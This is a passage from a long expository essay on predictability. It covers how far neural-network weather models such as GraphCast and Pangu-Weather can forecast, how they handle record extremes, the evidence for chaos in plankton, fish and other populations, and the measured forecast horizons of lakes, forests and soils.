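They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and fitted each one to the following 14 days. At ten days, the mean squared error was 86% lower than in forecasts from the original ERA5 states. Because this measure squares the errors, a typical error was about 63% smaller. All 732 forecasts improved, by 77% to 91%.

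For 61 of the starting times, they extended the fit to 32 days. These forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted forecasts for 33 days. Both figures are well beyond two weeks and also exceed the later estimates.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because the method needs the following month's weather to find the starting state. That state might also misrepresent the atmosphere. Some of the changes to it may correct ERA5's errors, while others may compensate for GraphCast's own faults. Similarly, a clock that loses five minutes a day will be right at noon tomorrow if it is set five minutes fast at noon today, even though that makes it wrong now.

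Adjusting a starting state can improve a forecast by correcting real errors in that state or by offsetting the model's own faults. A second model with different faults would benefit only from the real corrections. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the 732 starting states they had adjusted for GraphCast to Pangu-Weather, a network from a different team with a different design. The benefit peaked at four days, when the error was 21% lower on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same point. Some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. The test may understate the effect of the real corrections, since Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting moments and has no input for vertical wind. Even so, a large part of the improvement seems specific to GraphCast.

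Some evidence suggests that the adjustments partly correct errors in ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But applying the average adjustment to every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%. The rest of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each day. Temperature and wind adjustments made a day and a half apart bore little resemblance to each other, so a forecaster cannot learn them from last year's forecasts and reuse them.

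A good starting state can exist even for something nobody could predict. The angle in the logistic map doubles at each step, and doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left. If someone tosses a coin a thousand times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the fraction with those binary digits is a starting value from which the doubling rule reproduces every toss in order. That value is easy to find after the tosses, but finding it doesn't show whether coins are predictable.

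Vonich and Hakim's result is better evidence than that. Each of their longest fits adjusts about 1.6% as many numbers as there are in the month of weather it has to match, so much of the match must come from GraphCast's learned rules. But fits beyond 14 days needed 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, because they depended on increasingly fine adjustments. Part of the later weather may therefore be encoded in the last digits of the starting state, much as the coin tosses are. Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation is that large-scale weather is predictable for at least 30 days, though they say nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time.

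The adjustments were about as large as the typical errors in estimates of today's atmosphere. The better starting state is therefore consistent with current observations, but many other states fit them equally well. A superintelligence might narrow the choice by getting more out of the same observations. How far it could do so is unknown, and the experiment can't be used to estimate it because the forecaster was given information that a real one lacks.

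### Forecasting better by leaving things out

Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacks the real butterfly effect. In a physical model, smaller initial errors grow faster, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. In Pangu-Weather, small errors grew at the same steady rate as larger ones. In 2026 they found the same in networks with very different designs. These networks are still chaotic in the ordinary sense that small errors grow, but a forecaster who trusted them would expect better measurements to keep extending the forecast without limit.

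*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the networks' training data, which is *coarse-grained*, meaning that it describes only the large or slow features of the atmosphere. The ERA5 dataset has no record of individual gusts, and many networks train on only one snapshot every 6 or 24 hours.

Their oddest evidence comes from networks they trained to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's. A network trained on ERA5 produced useful "backcasts" reaching 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for the same design running forwards. Backcasting should be nearly impossible because friction and mixing make different past states of the atmosphere almost identical, just as different drops of milk stirred into coffee end in almost the same brown cup. A forecaster would have to recover the past from the minute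 differences that remain, and tiny errors grow rapidly when the equations run backwards. The smooth, simplified atmosphere in the network's data had lost much of the fine detail that makes weather hard to run backwards.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the explanation on Lorenz 96, a set of equations whose variables they could observe completely. Its 8 slow variables stand for large weather patterns, and its 256 fast ones stand for small-scale motion. They trained twelve networks of identical design, half to run forwards in time and half backwards. Some networks were given only the slow variables and others were given all of them, and the interval between snapshots varied from one to ten steps of the equations.

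The networks with complete data and the shortest interval behaved most like the real system. Their backcasts diverged, and their small errors grew rapidly, as Lorenz described. But they were about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables than the networks given only the slow variables at the longest interval. Those networks had learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking each one. The Lyapunov exponent of their slow variables was about an eighth of the true value.

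The true exponent did not change, because the fast variables still disturb the real system. A network that leaves them out avoids the errors that a detailed model makes in them. The method can therefore raise realised predictability without affecting intrinsic predictability.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks that move the weather forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Forecasts made with only the 24-hour network were useful for 9.3 days, and those made with only the 1-hour network for 2.0 days. Errors in the 1-hour network also began to grow in a way that resembled the butterfly effect, starting in the smallest features and spreading to larger ones. This comparison is less clean than the one with Lorenz 96, because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times to forecast a day, adding some error each time,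 and also produces fine detail that ERA5 barely contains. These faults may account for some of the difference in useful forecast length.

The two 2026 papers give different explanations for the missing butterfly effect. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the networks may lack it because small errors have little influence on large weather systems. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute its absence to training data that left out the small scales. The Lorenz 96 experiment favours the second explanation, or at least weakens the first. Its slow-only networks showed no butterfly effect even though the system they had learned from has one, so the effect's absence from a network is poor evidence that the atmosphere lacks it.

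### Forty years of data instead of 10³⁰

Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast weather well from past records alone. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ years of data. The neural networks learned to do it from about 40 years of ERA5 data.

The estimate concerned analogue forecasting, in which a forecaster searches the archive for a day when the whole atmosphere looked almost exactly as it does today and predicts that the same weather will follow. Close matches become extremely rare as the number of features that must agree grows. If a good match requires 33 independent features to agree, and each agrees on one day in ten, a full match occurs once in 10³³ days, or roughly 3 × 10³⁰ years.

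A neural network does not need a full match because it learns a smooth rule for how one state leads to the next, and can apply that rule to combinations of features that have never occurred before. It can also learn from similar events in other places. Coarse-graining helps too, because it slows error growth, so matches can be less exact. The data was richer than 40 years suggests, because ERA5 covers the whole globe and contains much physical knowledge from the model ECMWF used to make it.

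Better methods therefore overcame what had looked like a shortage of data. The estimate may well have been right about analogue forecasting, but it was a mistake to treat it as a limit on every way of learning from records. Claims that some ecological forecast would need thousands of years of data are suspect for the same reason, although lakes have no equivalent of the global archive of six-hourly weather observations.

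### Weather without precedent

A forecasting model that learns from past records might fail on events those records do not contain. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above from the training data for one version of the neural network FourCastNet. They then used it to forecast 20 real storms of Category 5, the strongest category.

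The network trained without strong storms predicted everyday weather and the paths of storms as well as the version trained on the full data, but it could not predict the storms' strength. Storms are stronger when their central pressure is lower, and in ERA5 the central pressure of a Category 5 storm falls below about 970 hectopascals. The network's forecasts hardly went below 980. When it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. A network trained without a random quarter of the data, but with the strong storms kept in, did not have this problem.

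Other versions were trained with the strong storms of just one ocean removed from their data, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These networks did much better at forecasting Category 5 storms in that ocean, apparently because they had learned from similar storms in the other.

In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues extended the question to local records in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind over a patch of the globe broke its record for the month, including more than 160,000 cases of record heat. Most of the networks beat HRES, ECMWF's detailed physical forecast, on ordinary weather, but HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third network, FuXi, on the records at almost every forecast range. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how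 extreme they would be, and the underestimate grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Several papers later that year disputed this conclusion, partly because a single forecast from these networks is roughly an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has an even chance of reaching 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. A network trained to minimise its squared error will forecast the average, 39°C, so it won't forecast a record even if it has the odds exactly right. HRES produces one possible version of tomorrow, which will sometimes be 42°C. It is fairer to compare *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes.

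Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's AI ensemble, WeatherNext 2. The gap was smaller when they checked against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, where the physical ensemble missed 62–63% of records entirely and the two AI ensembles missed 50–52%.

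In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found that all four of their AI ensembles beat the physical one on record heat and cold when scored against ERA5, while results for wind were mixed. For heat, the lead grew as they moved the threshold further beyond the old record. But about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on two-day forecasts of record heat came from cases in which no record fell, where it raised fewer false alarms. When a record did fall, its forecasts were about 3% worse than the physical ensemble's. Evidence about the most extreme heat is also limited, with only 28 cases far beyond the old record.

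Whether physical or AI models perform better therefore depends partly on how heavily the score penalizes each kind of error. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physical models tend to score better when only days with an extreme are counted, while AI models tend to score better when false alarms are penalized more than misses. Despite these differences, the models contained similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) statistically adjusted each model's forecasts before comparing them and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

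None of this overturns the result of Sun and colleagues. Record heat for Paris may be ordinary for Madrid, so a network's global training data often include something similar. A storm stronger than any on Earth in the past 40 years is harder for the network to forecast, but this weakness is specific to forecasting from past data alone. The equations of air flow still hold in conditions outside past records, and a superintelligence could use them alongside whatever it had learned from data.

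### How much the forecasts in use have gained

The networks have clearly improved short forecasts. In Wessel and colleagues' tests, WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better than ECMWF's physical ensemble on three-day forecasts of temperature over land. A standard statistical correction closed part of that gap by improving the physical ensemble by 14%. The networks also need far less computing power, and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor.

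Their lead extends to predicting the positions of tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared forecasts of 41 storms from 2025. FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's position better than ECMWF's physical ensemble did for about 90% of them. But it underestimated the strongest winds, which ECMWF's ensemble predicted more accurately.

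The advantage shrinks as forecasts get longer. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the AI ensembles beat the physical one by 18–34% on record heat two days ahead, and by 2–10% ten days ahead. So far, the networks have improved forecasts within the existing horizon more than they have extended it.

Forecasts from the best of the Pangu-Weather networks are useful for a little over nine days by the 0.6 threshold. If Zhang's 2019 estimate of a limit of about 15 days is right, forecasts for the middle latitudes could gain roughly six more days, but this would require an estimate of the atmosphere's starting state ten times more accurate than today's. A superintelligence could probably gain some of those days from existing observations, but nobody has shown that it could gain all of them without new instruments.

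## How common chaos is in ecosystems

Meteorologists agree that the atmosphere is chaotic, but ecologists have argued for fifty years about whether animal and plant populations are. If few are, most failed ecological forecasts must result from noise, too little data or poor models, and greater intelligence may help more with some of those problems than with chaos.

### How a population becomes chaotic

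A single population can become chaotic if it grows so fast that it overshoots the number its surroundings can support and then crashes. Ecologists call this *overcompensation*. In the Ricker model of a lake that can support 40 million fish, a stock of 20 million grows smoothly to 40 million if the growth rate *r* is 1. If *r* is 3, the stock jumps to 90 million in a year, and overcrowding cuts it to 2 million the year after. At this higher growth rate, a forecast that starts from 20 million fish when the lake really holds 21 million stays fairly close to the true number for three years. By the sixth year, the forecast is 67 million and the true number is 27 million.

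Predators and prey can also make each other's numbers rise and fall. The prey multiply, the predators multiply after them, then the prey collapse and the predators starve. This cycle is easy to forecast when it repeats regularly, but a third species or the changing seasons can make it chaotic.

Chaos arises more easily in ecosystems with more species, especially if the species affect one another unequally. *Phase transition to chaos in complex ecosystems with non-reciprocal species-resource interactions* (2023) describes simulations with 256 species and 256 resources, in which the benefit a species gets from a resource can differ from how much it depletes that resource. Such ecosystems can become chaotic if they are large enough.

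### Telling chaos from noise

Chaos and noise both produce jagged population graphs, but researchers can tell them apart by comparing what happened after moments when the population was in nearly the same state. In a chaotic population with little noise, the paths that follow two such moments stay close for a while and then separate, whereas if noise dominates, they may differ from the start. The comparison requires many pairs of similar moments, and a short record contains few.

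A count of one species also leaves out its food and its predators. Researchers partly compensate by using several past counts together. For example, a lake with thirty million fish after three years of decline is probably in a different state from one with thirty million after three years of growth.

*Ecological systems in a modeling perspective* (Lindström, 2026) shows that even a long population record may provide little evidence of non-linear growth. Lindström modelled cells growing non-linearly in a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients, with chance births and deaths as the only noise. Standard statistical tests penalise each extra parameter, so they select a linear model unless the data clearly justify a non-linear one. The evidence for non-linearity came mainly from periods when the population was low, which are rare in large populations. Lindström concludes that some of the most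 studied laboratory records in ecology, with a few hundred counts each, are barely long enough for such tests to detect non-linearity. Chaos requires non-linearity, so it is even harder to establish.

### A survey of 172 populations

In the 1970s the ecologist Robert May showed that simple population models could be chaotic, and ecologists began to look for chaos in real population counts. A survey in 1995 found it in only about a tenth of 27 field records, and another in 2007 found it in one of 634. According to Physics Today's *Ecology is more chaotic than previously thought* (2022), when the ecologist Stephan Munch later raised the subject with colleagues, one asked whether they hadn't already disproved it in the 1990s.

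Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, suspected that earlier surveys had found little chaos because of their methods. Most had used one-dimensional models, in which the next population count depends only on the present one and the effects of predators and food are treated as noise.

They first tested six methods of detecting chaos on simulated populations, some chaotic and some not, with records about as short and noisy as real ones. Three methods failed, including one that measures how fast similar stretches of a record separate. It wrongly found chaos in 66% of the non-chaotic series because noise also makes similar stretches separate.

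The Jacobian method was the most reliable. It predicts each count from one or more earlier counts using a linear rule. It refits the rule at every point, giving more weight to times when the population was in a similar state. The slopes of these rules show how much a small error would grow or shrink at each step. Multiplying these effects along the record gives an estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, and the method classes the population as chaotic if the exponent is clearly positive. The other two methods that passed look for repeated patterns in the record and for regularities in the order of its rises and falls.

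| Method | Chaotic simulations missed | Non-chaotic simulations called chaotic | Real populations called chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 29% | 4% | 34% |
| Recurrence quantification | 37% | 13% | 41% |
| Permutation entropy | 26% | 18% | 51% |

The real populations came from a global database of 4,471 series, of which only 172 were long and reliable enough to use, with between 30 and 197 counts each. The 34% figure is probably too low, because the Jacobian method misses chaos far more often than it detects chaos that isn't there. If *p* is the true share of chaotic populations, the method should classify 0.71*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*) of all populations as chaotic. Setting this equal to 0.34 gives a *p* of about 45%. This correction relies on error rates from simulations, which may differ from those for real populations.

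When Rogers, Johnson and Munch restricted the Jacobian method to one dimension, the share of series classified as chaotic fell from 34% to 9.9%. With the standard one-dimensional population equations, it fell to 6% or less. The older surveys could therefore have missed most of the chaos even in good data. Chaos was also harder to detect in short records. When the researchers cut the 58 chaotic series to their last 30 counts, 24 were no longer classified as chaotic.

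Chaos was most common in plankton, appearing in 81% of the time series for plant-like plankton and 77% of those for animal plankton. The share was 43% for insects, 29% for bony fish, 18% for birds and 16% for mammals. The plankton and fish figures are less general than they look, because 33 of the 34 plankton series came from one location, as did 15 of the 17 fish series. As a check, the researchers analysed animal plankton from three lakes and found chaos in 47% of those series. When they counted each location in the main survey once, 21% of locations were chaotic.

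*Distinguishing Stochastic Fluctuations from Deterministic Population Dynamics* (Flagg, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the sign of a Lyapunov exponent estimated from noisy counts is reliable. In its simulations, enough noise gave a non-chaotic population a positive exponent, while noise in a chaotic model of flour beetles hid the chaos.

This is a good reason to doubt a positive exponent for any single noisy population. It is a weaker objection to the survey, because Rogers, Johnson and Munch had measured their error rates on noisy simulations. They had also checked whether noise was producing the result in the real series. If it were, the series that were hardest to predict should have been classified as chaotic more often, and they were not.

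The ecologist Aaron King cautioned in Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Chaos Found to Lurk in Ecosystems* that the classical idea of chaos assumes the underlying rules stay the same, whereas climate change is altering them.

### Chaos in tanks and flasks

The most thorough demonstration of chaos in a whole food web comes from a plastic cylinder holding 90 litres of Baltic Sea water. *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (Benincà, Huisman and colleagues, 2008) analyses counts of the bacteria, algae, grazers and predators in the water, taken twice a week for 2,319 days. Their abundances rose and fell by several orders of magnitude, even though temperature and lighting followed a fixed routine.

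A neural network trained on the counts explained 70–90% of the variation in most groups a few days ahead, but did much worse at 15 to 30 days. Random disturbances can also make forecasts decay, so the researchers compared the network with the best linear model. Within a few time steps the network was significantly better for every species, suggesting that the dynamics were non-linear. The researchers then estimated the Lyapunov exponent at about 0.057 per day by tracking how similar stretches of the record separated, and found nearly the same value for each of the nine variables they could test. A fitted model of the food web, which is less vulnerable to noise, gave 0.04 per day.

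At those rates an error doubles every 12 to 17 days. By the horizon formula, counting the plankton ten times more accurately would add six to eight weeks to a forecast, if the model were good enough and noise did not limit the forecast first. The horizon is otherwise 15 to 30 days, so better measurement might extend it considerably.

Telesh, Schubert and colleagues (2019) ran replicated tanks for a year and also found signs of chaos, at several levels of the food web (*Chaos theory discloses triggers and drivers of plankton dynamics in stable environment*), which makes it less likely that the single-tank result was a fluke.

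Much simpler communities can apparently be chaotic too. In *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations*, Behringer, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025) grew two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* together. One strain makes too much methionine, a nutrient that the other cannot make and must get from the first. For 90 days the researchers moved a tenth of each culture into fresh food, either every two days or every ten.

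The cultures settled at about 99% producers and 1% dependants when fed every two days, but the proportions swung erratically when they were fed every ten days. The producers use up the sugar in the first hours, and the dependants then grow on leaked methionine, waste and eventually dead cells. Each transfer carries some of these leftovers into the next round, where they change which strain outgrows the other.

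Feeding every ten days for 90 days gives only nine transfers, far too few to establish chaos from the counts alone, so the evidence for chaos comes from a model that Behringer and colleagues fitted to the cultures. The model has a positive Lyapunov exponent when feeding is every ten days. But it wrongly predicts that the dependent strain will die out when feeding is every two days, whereas in the flasks the strain survived at about 1%. The experiment is convincing evidence that less frequent feeding makes the mixture erratic, but somewhat weaker evidence that the cause is chaos.

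Another way to test for chaos is to repeat an experiment from different starting numbers. The Russian biologist Georgii Gause did this in the 1930s with single-celled predators feeding on yeast and with predatory mites feeding on other mites. Mühlbauer, Harpole and Clark (2022), in *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments*, trained a forecasting method on one replicate and used it to predict another. Replicates often diverged quickly even when they started with similar numbers, and most of the estimated exponents were positive.

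The yeast experiments lasted at most about a week, however, and the researchers estimated the exponents from the growth of forecast errors, which noise can also cause. They attribute the errors to a mixture of chaos, other non-linear effects and chance. One of the non-linear effects was that dense yeast sank to the bottom, where the predators could not eat it. A forecaster who knew about the sinking could allow for it, whereas knowing that a system is chaotic does not remove the error it causes.

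### Erratic species and steady totals

A community's overall structure can be predictable even when its individual species are not. In *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species*, Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2024) simulated 500 species with strong, randomly chosen effects on one another and a little immigration to prevent extinctions. At any time, about nine species made up 90% of the community. Rare species would soon replace some of these, and the same combination never closely recurred.

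Yet the number of species at each level of abundance hardly changed. At any one time, a few species were abundant and a great many were very rare, much as a single species followed over a very long time was occasionally abundant and usually very rare. A manager could confidently predict that about nine species would dominate the community next year, but could not predict which species they would be.

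The simulation also shows why a random model that fits the data does not rule out chaos. The simulation has no randomness after it starts, but Mallmin and colleagues could reproduce the statistics of a typical species with an equation whose growth rate varies at random. Megías, Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent determination of stability regimes in natural ecological communities*, describe real communities with similar equations and classify them by whether a typical species fluctuates by more or less than its average abundance. Their method can estimate extinction risk without determining whether the fluctuations are chaotic. Not all theorists expect chaos in microbes. *A minimal generalized Lotka-Volterra model* (2026) argues that microbial communities are stable but close to the point where chaos begins.

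Field data also show chaos more often in individual species than in totals. Rogers, Munch and colleagues (2023), in *Intermittent instability is widespread in plankton communities*, analysed monthly plankton records from 17 lakes and 4 marine sites. They found chaos in 52% of the series for individual species or similarly narrow groups, 42% of those for broader groups such as copepods, and only 7% of those for total plant or animal plankton. The totals were also easier to predict. Small disturbances were most likely to grow in spring, when plankton multiply fastest, so forecasts made then should be trusted less than those made at more stable times of year.

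### Where chaos limits a manager

Chaotic populations of smaller organisms have shorter forecast horizons. Rogers, Johnson and Munch found that, among chaotic populations, the Lyapunov exponent falls roughly as body mass to the power −1/6. All else being equal, an animal a million times heavier has a forecast horizon ten times as long. A copepod, a tiny crustacean of the kind in the Baltic tank, might weigh a hundredth of a milligram. Scaling up from the tank's forecast horizon of 15 to 30 days gives five to ten months for a chaotic population of voles and one to three years for a chaotic population of large cod.

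Benincà and colleagues suggest a different rule, that food webs in general lose predictability after 5 to 15 generations. The two rules give very different horizons for large animals. Wolves have a generation time of almost five years, so the generation rule gives a horizon of roughly 25 to 75 years, while the mass rule gives two or three years. The mass rule is based on data from about 75 populations, while the generation rule is based on a single tank. But a few dozen annual counts can hardly reveal errors that take decades to grow, so the mass rule's data may leave out the populations with the longest horizons.

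For plankton, both rules give a prediction horizon shorter than the period a manager cares about. A water company probably can't predict from present counts which alga will bloom in three months, though it may do better with the total amount of algae. Insect pests are similar over a few seasons. A chaotic fish stock may still be predictable enough to set next year's catch limit, but not to make a ten-year plan. About seven in ten of the fish series showed no sign of chaos.

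The survey included no trees. If the generation rule holds for a tree that first reproduces at age twenty, chaos in tree numbers would take at least a century to make a forecast useless. For a forester planning thirty years ahead, the bigger threats are drought and outbreaks of bark beetles, whose numbers may be chaotic over a much shorter time.

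## How far ahead ecosystems can be forecast

Chaos is one of several things that can limit how far ahead an ecological forecast is useful, and a forecaster can measure that limit without knowing its cause. Pennekamp (2017) recommends assessing the limit separately for each quantity. Measured limits range from six hours for topsoil temperature to several decades for the height of some trees.

### The same forecasts with different thresholds

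Shukla, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Near-Term Water Quality Forecasting with Explainable Machine Learning*, forecast algae in a small drinking-water reservoir in Virginia one to seven days ahead. They trained a machine-learning model on 1,240 days of readings to predict chlorophyll, a standard proxy for the amount of algae, and tested it on 311 later days. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, rose from about 2.1 micrograms per litre one day ahead to about 4.1 a week ahead.

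If the error rises evenly over the week, the forecast horizon depends as follows on how large an error the water company can tolerate.

| Tolerated error (micrograms per litre) | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 3 | 3 days |
| 4 | 6 days |
| 5 | More than 7 days |

The forecast horizon also depends on the score used. Many ecological forecasters now use the *continuous ranked probability score*, which compares the probabilities a forecast gave to all possible values with the value that occurred. It penalises forecasts that are wrong, overconfident or too vague. If the forecast is a single number, the score equals the size of the error. The same model's score rose from 1.4 to 3.1 over the week. A threshold of 2.5 would give a horizon of about four days, compared with two days using the root-mean-square error.

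Shukla and colleagues compared the model only with an ensemble of ten versions of itself, so these figures don't show whether it beats a simple guess, such as that tomorrow will be like today. That guess might do quite well, because the present chlorophyll level carried about 70% of the weight in the model's one-day forecasts and still about 50% at seven days.

The choice of threshold matters even more when forecasting slow systems. In *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited*, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used the forest model iLand to predict the height of the tallest trees at 269 sites in the city forest of Freiburg, Germany, from age 45 to age 110. Foresters there sort stands into yield classes by how much timber they produce. The researchers counted a forecast as useful while its error was smaller than the gap to the next class. The forecasts for Norway spruce failed, on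 average, before the trees were 75 years old, and those for Douglas fir failed at once. When the researchers allowed an error of two classes, the forecasts for three of the five species lasted the full 65 years.

The "true" heights in this test came from standard growth tables, because foresters had measured each stand only three times in 30 years. The test is therefore poor evidence about iLand, though it is still good evidence about thresholds.

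### Tolerances, baselines and simulated worlds

Wesselkamp and colleagues call a forecast limit *absolute* when it depends on a fixed tolerance, as it did for the trees. A *relative* limit is the time at which a forecast stops beating a baseline. They calculated relative limits for a neural network that imitates ECMWF's land surface model, with past measurements from a weather station in south-west France as the baseline. Soil temperature forecasts beat the baseline for only six hours at the surface but for about 11 days in the deepest layer. Soil moisture forecasts beat it for about three days at the surface, 20 days just below the surface and four days in the deepest layer.

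Wesselkamp suggests in a blog post about the work, *Predictability or pondering prediction*, that uncertainty about the weather is the main limit on soil forecasts. That is plausible for a real forecast, but it does not explain the six-hour figure very well, because the network in this test received a reconstruction of the actual weather. The network's output also covers squares 31 km wide, whereas the thermometer was in one place. Better local data might lengthen the horizon a good deal, even without better weather forecasts.

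The *potential* limit is how long a model can forecast its own simulated world before it does no better than the long-run average. Meteorologists run similar tests, called twin experiments, on the atmosphere. Wesselkamp and colleagues calculated this limit for a Ricker population that was not chaotic, adding small random changes to its growth rate and carrying capacity. In one run the limit was nine generations. When they repeated the forecast from other starting times, the limit averaged 16 generations. It was 22 when they averaged the scores first and then found when the forecast stopped being useful on average.

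Losing forecast skill matters little in that model, because the population stays near its carrying capacity and the long-run average is a good forecast. In Petchey and colleagues' chaotic version of the model, forecasts also lose their skill fairly soon, but the average is a poor guide to any one year. A short relative horizon can therefore mean either that a system is erratic or that it is so steady that nobody can improve on the average.

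### Choosing what to forecast

Petchey and colleagues also simulated a group of competing species that evolve, and forecast them with a model that left evolution out. They could forecast the species' total mass further ahead than the abundance of a single species, probably because one competitor gains when another declines. When they removed evolution from the simulation, they could forecast both about equally far ahead.

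Each group of organisms in the Baltic plankton tank had its own forecast horizon, defined as the time at which the forecasts explained less than 60% of the variation. The smallest organisms all had short horizons, while those of larger organisms ranged from short to long. Groups that ate or were eaten by more of the others seemed to have shorter horizons, but with so few groups this could be chance.

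A forecast horizon can also be measured in distance. Petchey and colleagues used the mix of birds counted on one North American survey route to predict the mix on another, and the correlation stayed above 0.7 for routes up to just over 600 km apart. They also predicted which newly introduced plants the caterpillars of Central Europe would eat, based on the plants the insects already ate. These forecasts improved with evolutionary distance between plants. Predicting which plant families a caterpillar would eat was easier than predicting which close relatives it would eat within a family.

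Forecasts of an event's timing can reach further ahead than forecasts of daily amounts. Petchey and colleagues cite work that predicted when an influenza outbreak would peak up to seven weeks ahead, even though the spread of such diseases is non-linear and can be chaotic. A health service can use such a forecast to decide when to have beds ready, without a forecast of the number of cases each day.

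Reservoir managers have a similar interest in *turnover*, the day in autumn when the surface has cooled enough for the water to mix from top to bottom. Thomas (2020) forecast it for Falling Creek Reservoir, also in Virginia, using a model corrected daily with sensor readings. The forecasts gave the correct day a better than even chance 14 days ahead in 2018 but only four days ahead in 2019, possibly because the water briefly separated into layers again after it first mixed that year. Two autumns are too few to tell which figure is typical.

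Sometimes a forecast has no single horizon. Petchey and colleagues describe a study that estimated the risk of a population collapsing. The estimate was fairly certain for the near and distant future but not for the time between. A conservation manager might know that a small population will survive this year and will not last two centuries, but have no useful forecast of whether it will survive the next thirty years.

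### 100,000 forecasts of seven lakes

The largest comparison of ecological forecasts so far comes from a public competition, the NEON Forecasting Challenge. The National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON) monitors lakes, forests and other sites across the United States, and anyone may forecast its measurements before it collects them. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* (Olsson, Carey and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100,475 forecasts, submitted in 2023, of surface temperature and dissolved oxygen in seven lakes. Each forecast covered the next 30 days, and entrants had to state how uncertain they were.

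The baseline was the average for the same date in earlier years. Over the full 30 days, only 10 of the 29 temperature models and 6 of the 15 oxygen models beat it, and the margins were small. The best temperature model scored 0.22°C better than the baseline, and the successful oxygen models scored 0.01 to 0.08 milligrams per litre better.

| Type of temperature model | Beat the baseline |
|---|---|
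| Machine learning | 3 of 3 |
| Process-based (equations for heat and mixing) | 4 of 8 |
| Combinations of several models | 2 of 4 |
| Simple statistical models | 1 of 13 |

The 29th model was a second baseline, which assumed that the temperature would stay as it was.

Process-based models did better than machine learning up to about ten days ahead, and worse after that. A process-based model called FLARE-GLM was the best for the first 16 days and beat the baseline for 19 of the 30. A machine-learning model, a random forest, ranked ninth of the ten successful models up to four days ahead but first at 30 days. Only XGBoost, the machine-learning method Shukla and colleagues used for algae, beat the baseline at every range.

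Nine of the ten successful models used air temperature forecasts, which are much less reliable beyond about ten days ahead. Olsson and colleagues think this may explain why the process-based models' forecasts also got worse at around that point, but they did not test this. Machine learning also produced the three best oxygen models, but nobody entered a process-based model for oxygen, so the competition's results cannot be used to tell which approach predicts oxygen better.

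Many of the unsuccessful models predicted too narrow a range of temperatures. They accounted for uncertainty in the weather forecast but not in their own equations, so the measured temperature often fell outside the range. Two of the machine-learning models had the same fault in their short-term forecasts, but their scores improved over the first week as growing uncertainty in the weather forecasts widened their ranges to a more sensible size. A forecaster could have corrected the ranges without learning anything new about lakes.

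The horizon also varied from lake to lake. On average, the ten successful models beat the baseline for all 30 days at two lakes in North Dakota, but for at most 12 days at four other lakes. The North Dakota lakes were unusually warm in 2023, especially in May and June, so the baseline, which was the average of earlier years, was a poor guess. The lakes had only three to seven years of earlier records, and a record that short can easily lack a year like 2023. The longer horizon at the North Dakota lakes therefore doesn't necessarily mean they were easier to forecast.

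### Where the error comes from

Dietze, in *Prediction in ecology*, breaks the uncertainty of a forecast into parts. If the parts are independent and the model is close to linear over one step, the variance of the next forecast (its squared uncertainty) is approximately

*a*² × (variance of the present state) + *b*² × (variance of the weather and other outside influences) + *c*² × (variance of the parameters) + (variance of the process error)

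The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* measure how strongly the forecast responds to a small change in the state, the outside influences and the parameters, respectively. *Process error* is the model's error in predicting the change from one step to the next, including error caused by truly random events.

The first part behaves differently from the others because each step passes its result to the next. An error in the starting state grows exponentially if *a* is greater than 1, as in a chaotic system, and fades if *a* is less than 1.

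Dietze applied this to an old forest in Michigan, forecasting how much carbon dioxide it would absorb or release in each half-hour of the next 16 days. The value of *a* was about 0.8, so only a tenth of a starting error remained after five hours. Dietze estimated the shares of the half-hourly uncertainty in two ways, so most are given here as ranges.

| Source of uncertainty | Each half-hour | Total over 16 days |
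|---|---|---|
| Process error | 73–81% | 4% |
| Weather | 12–21% | 39% |
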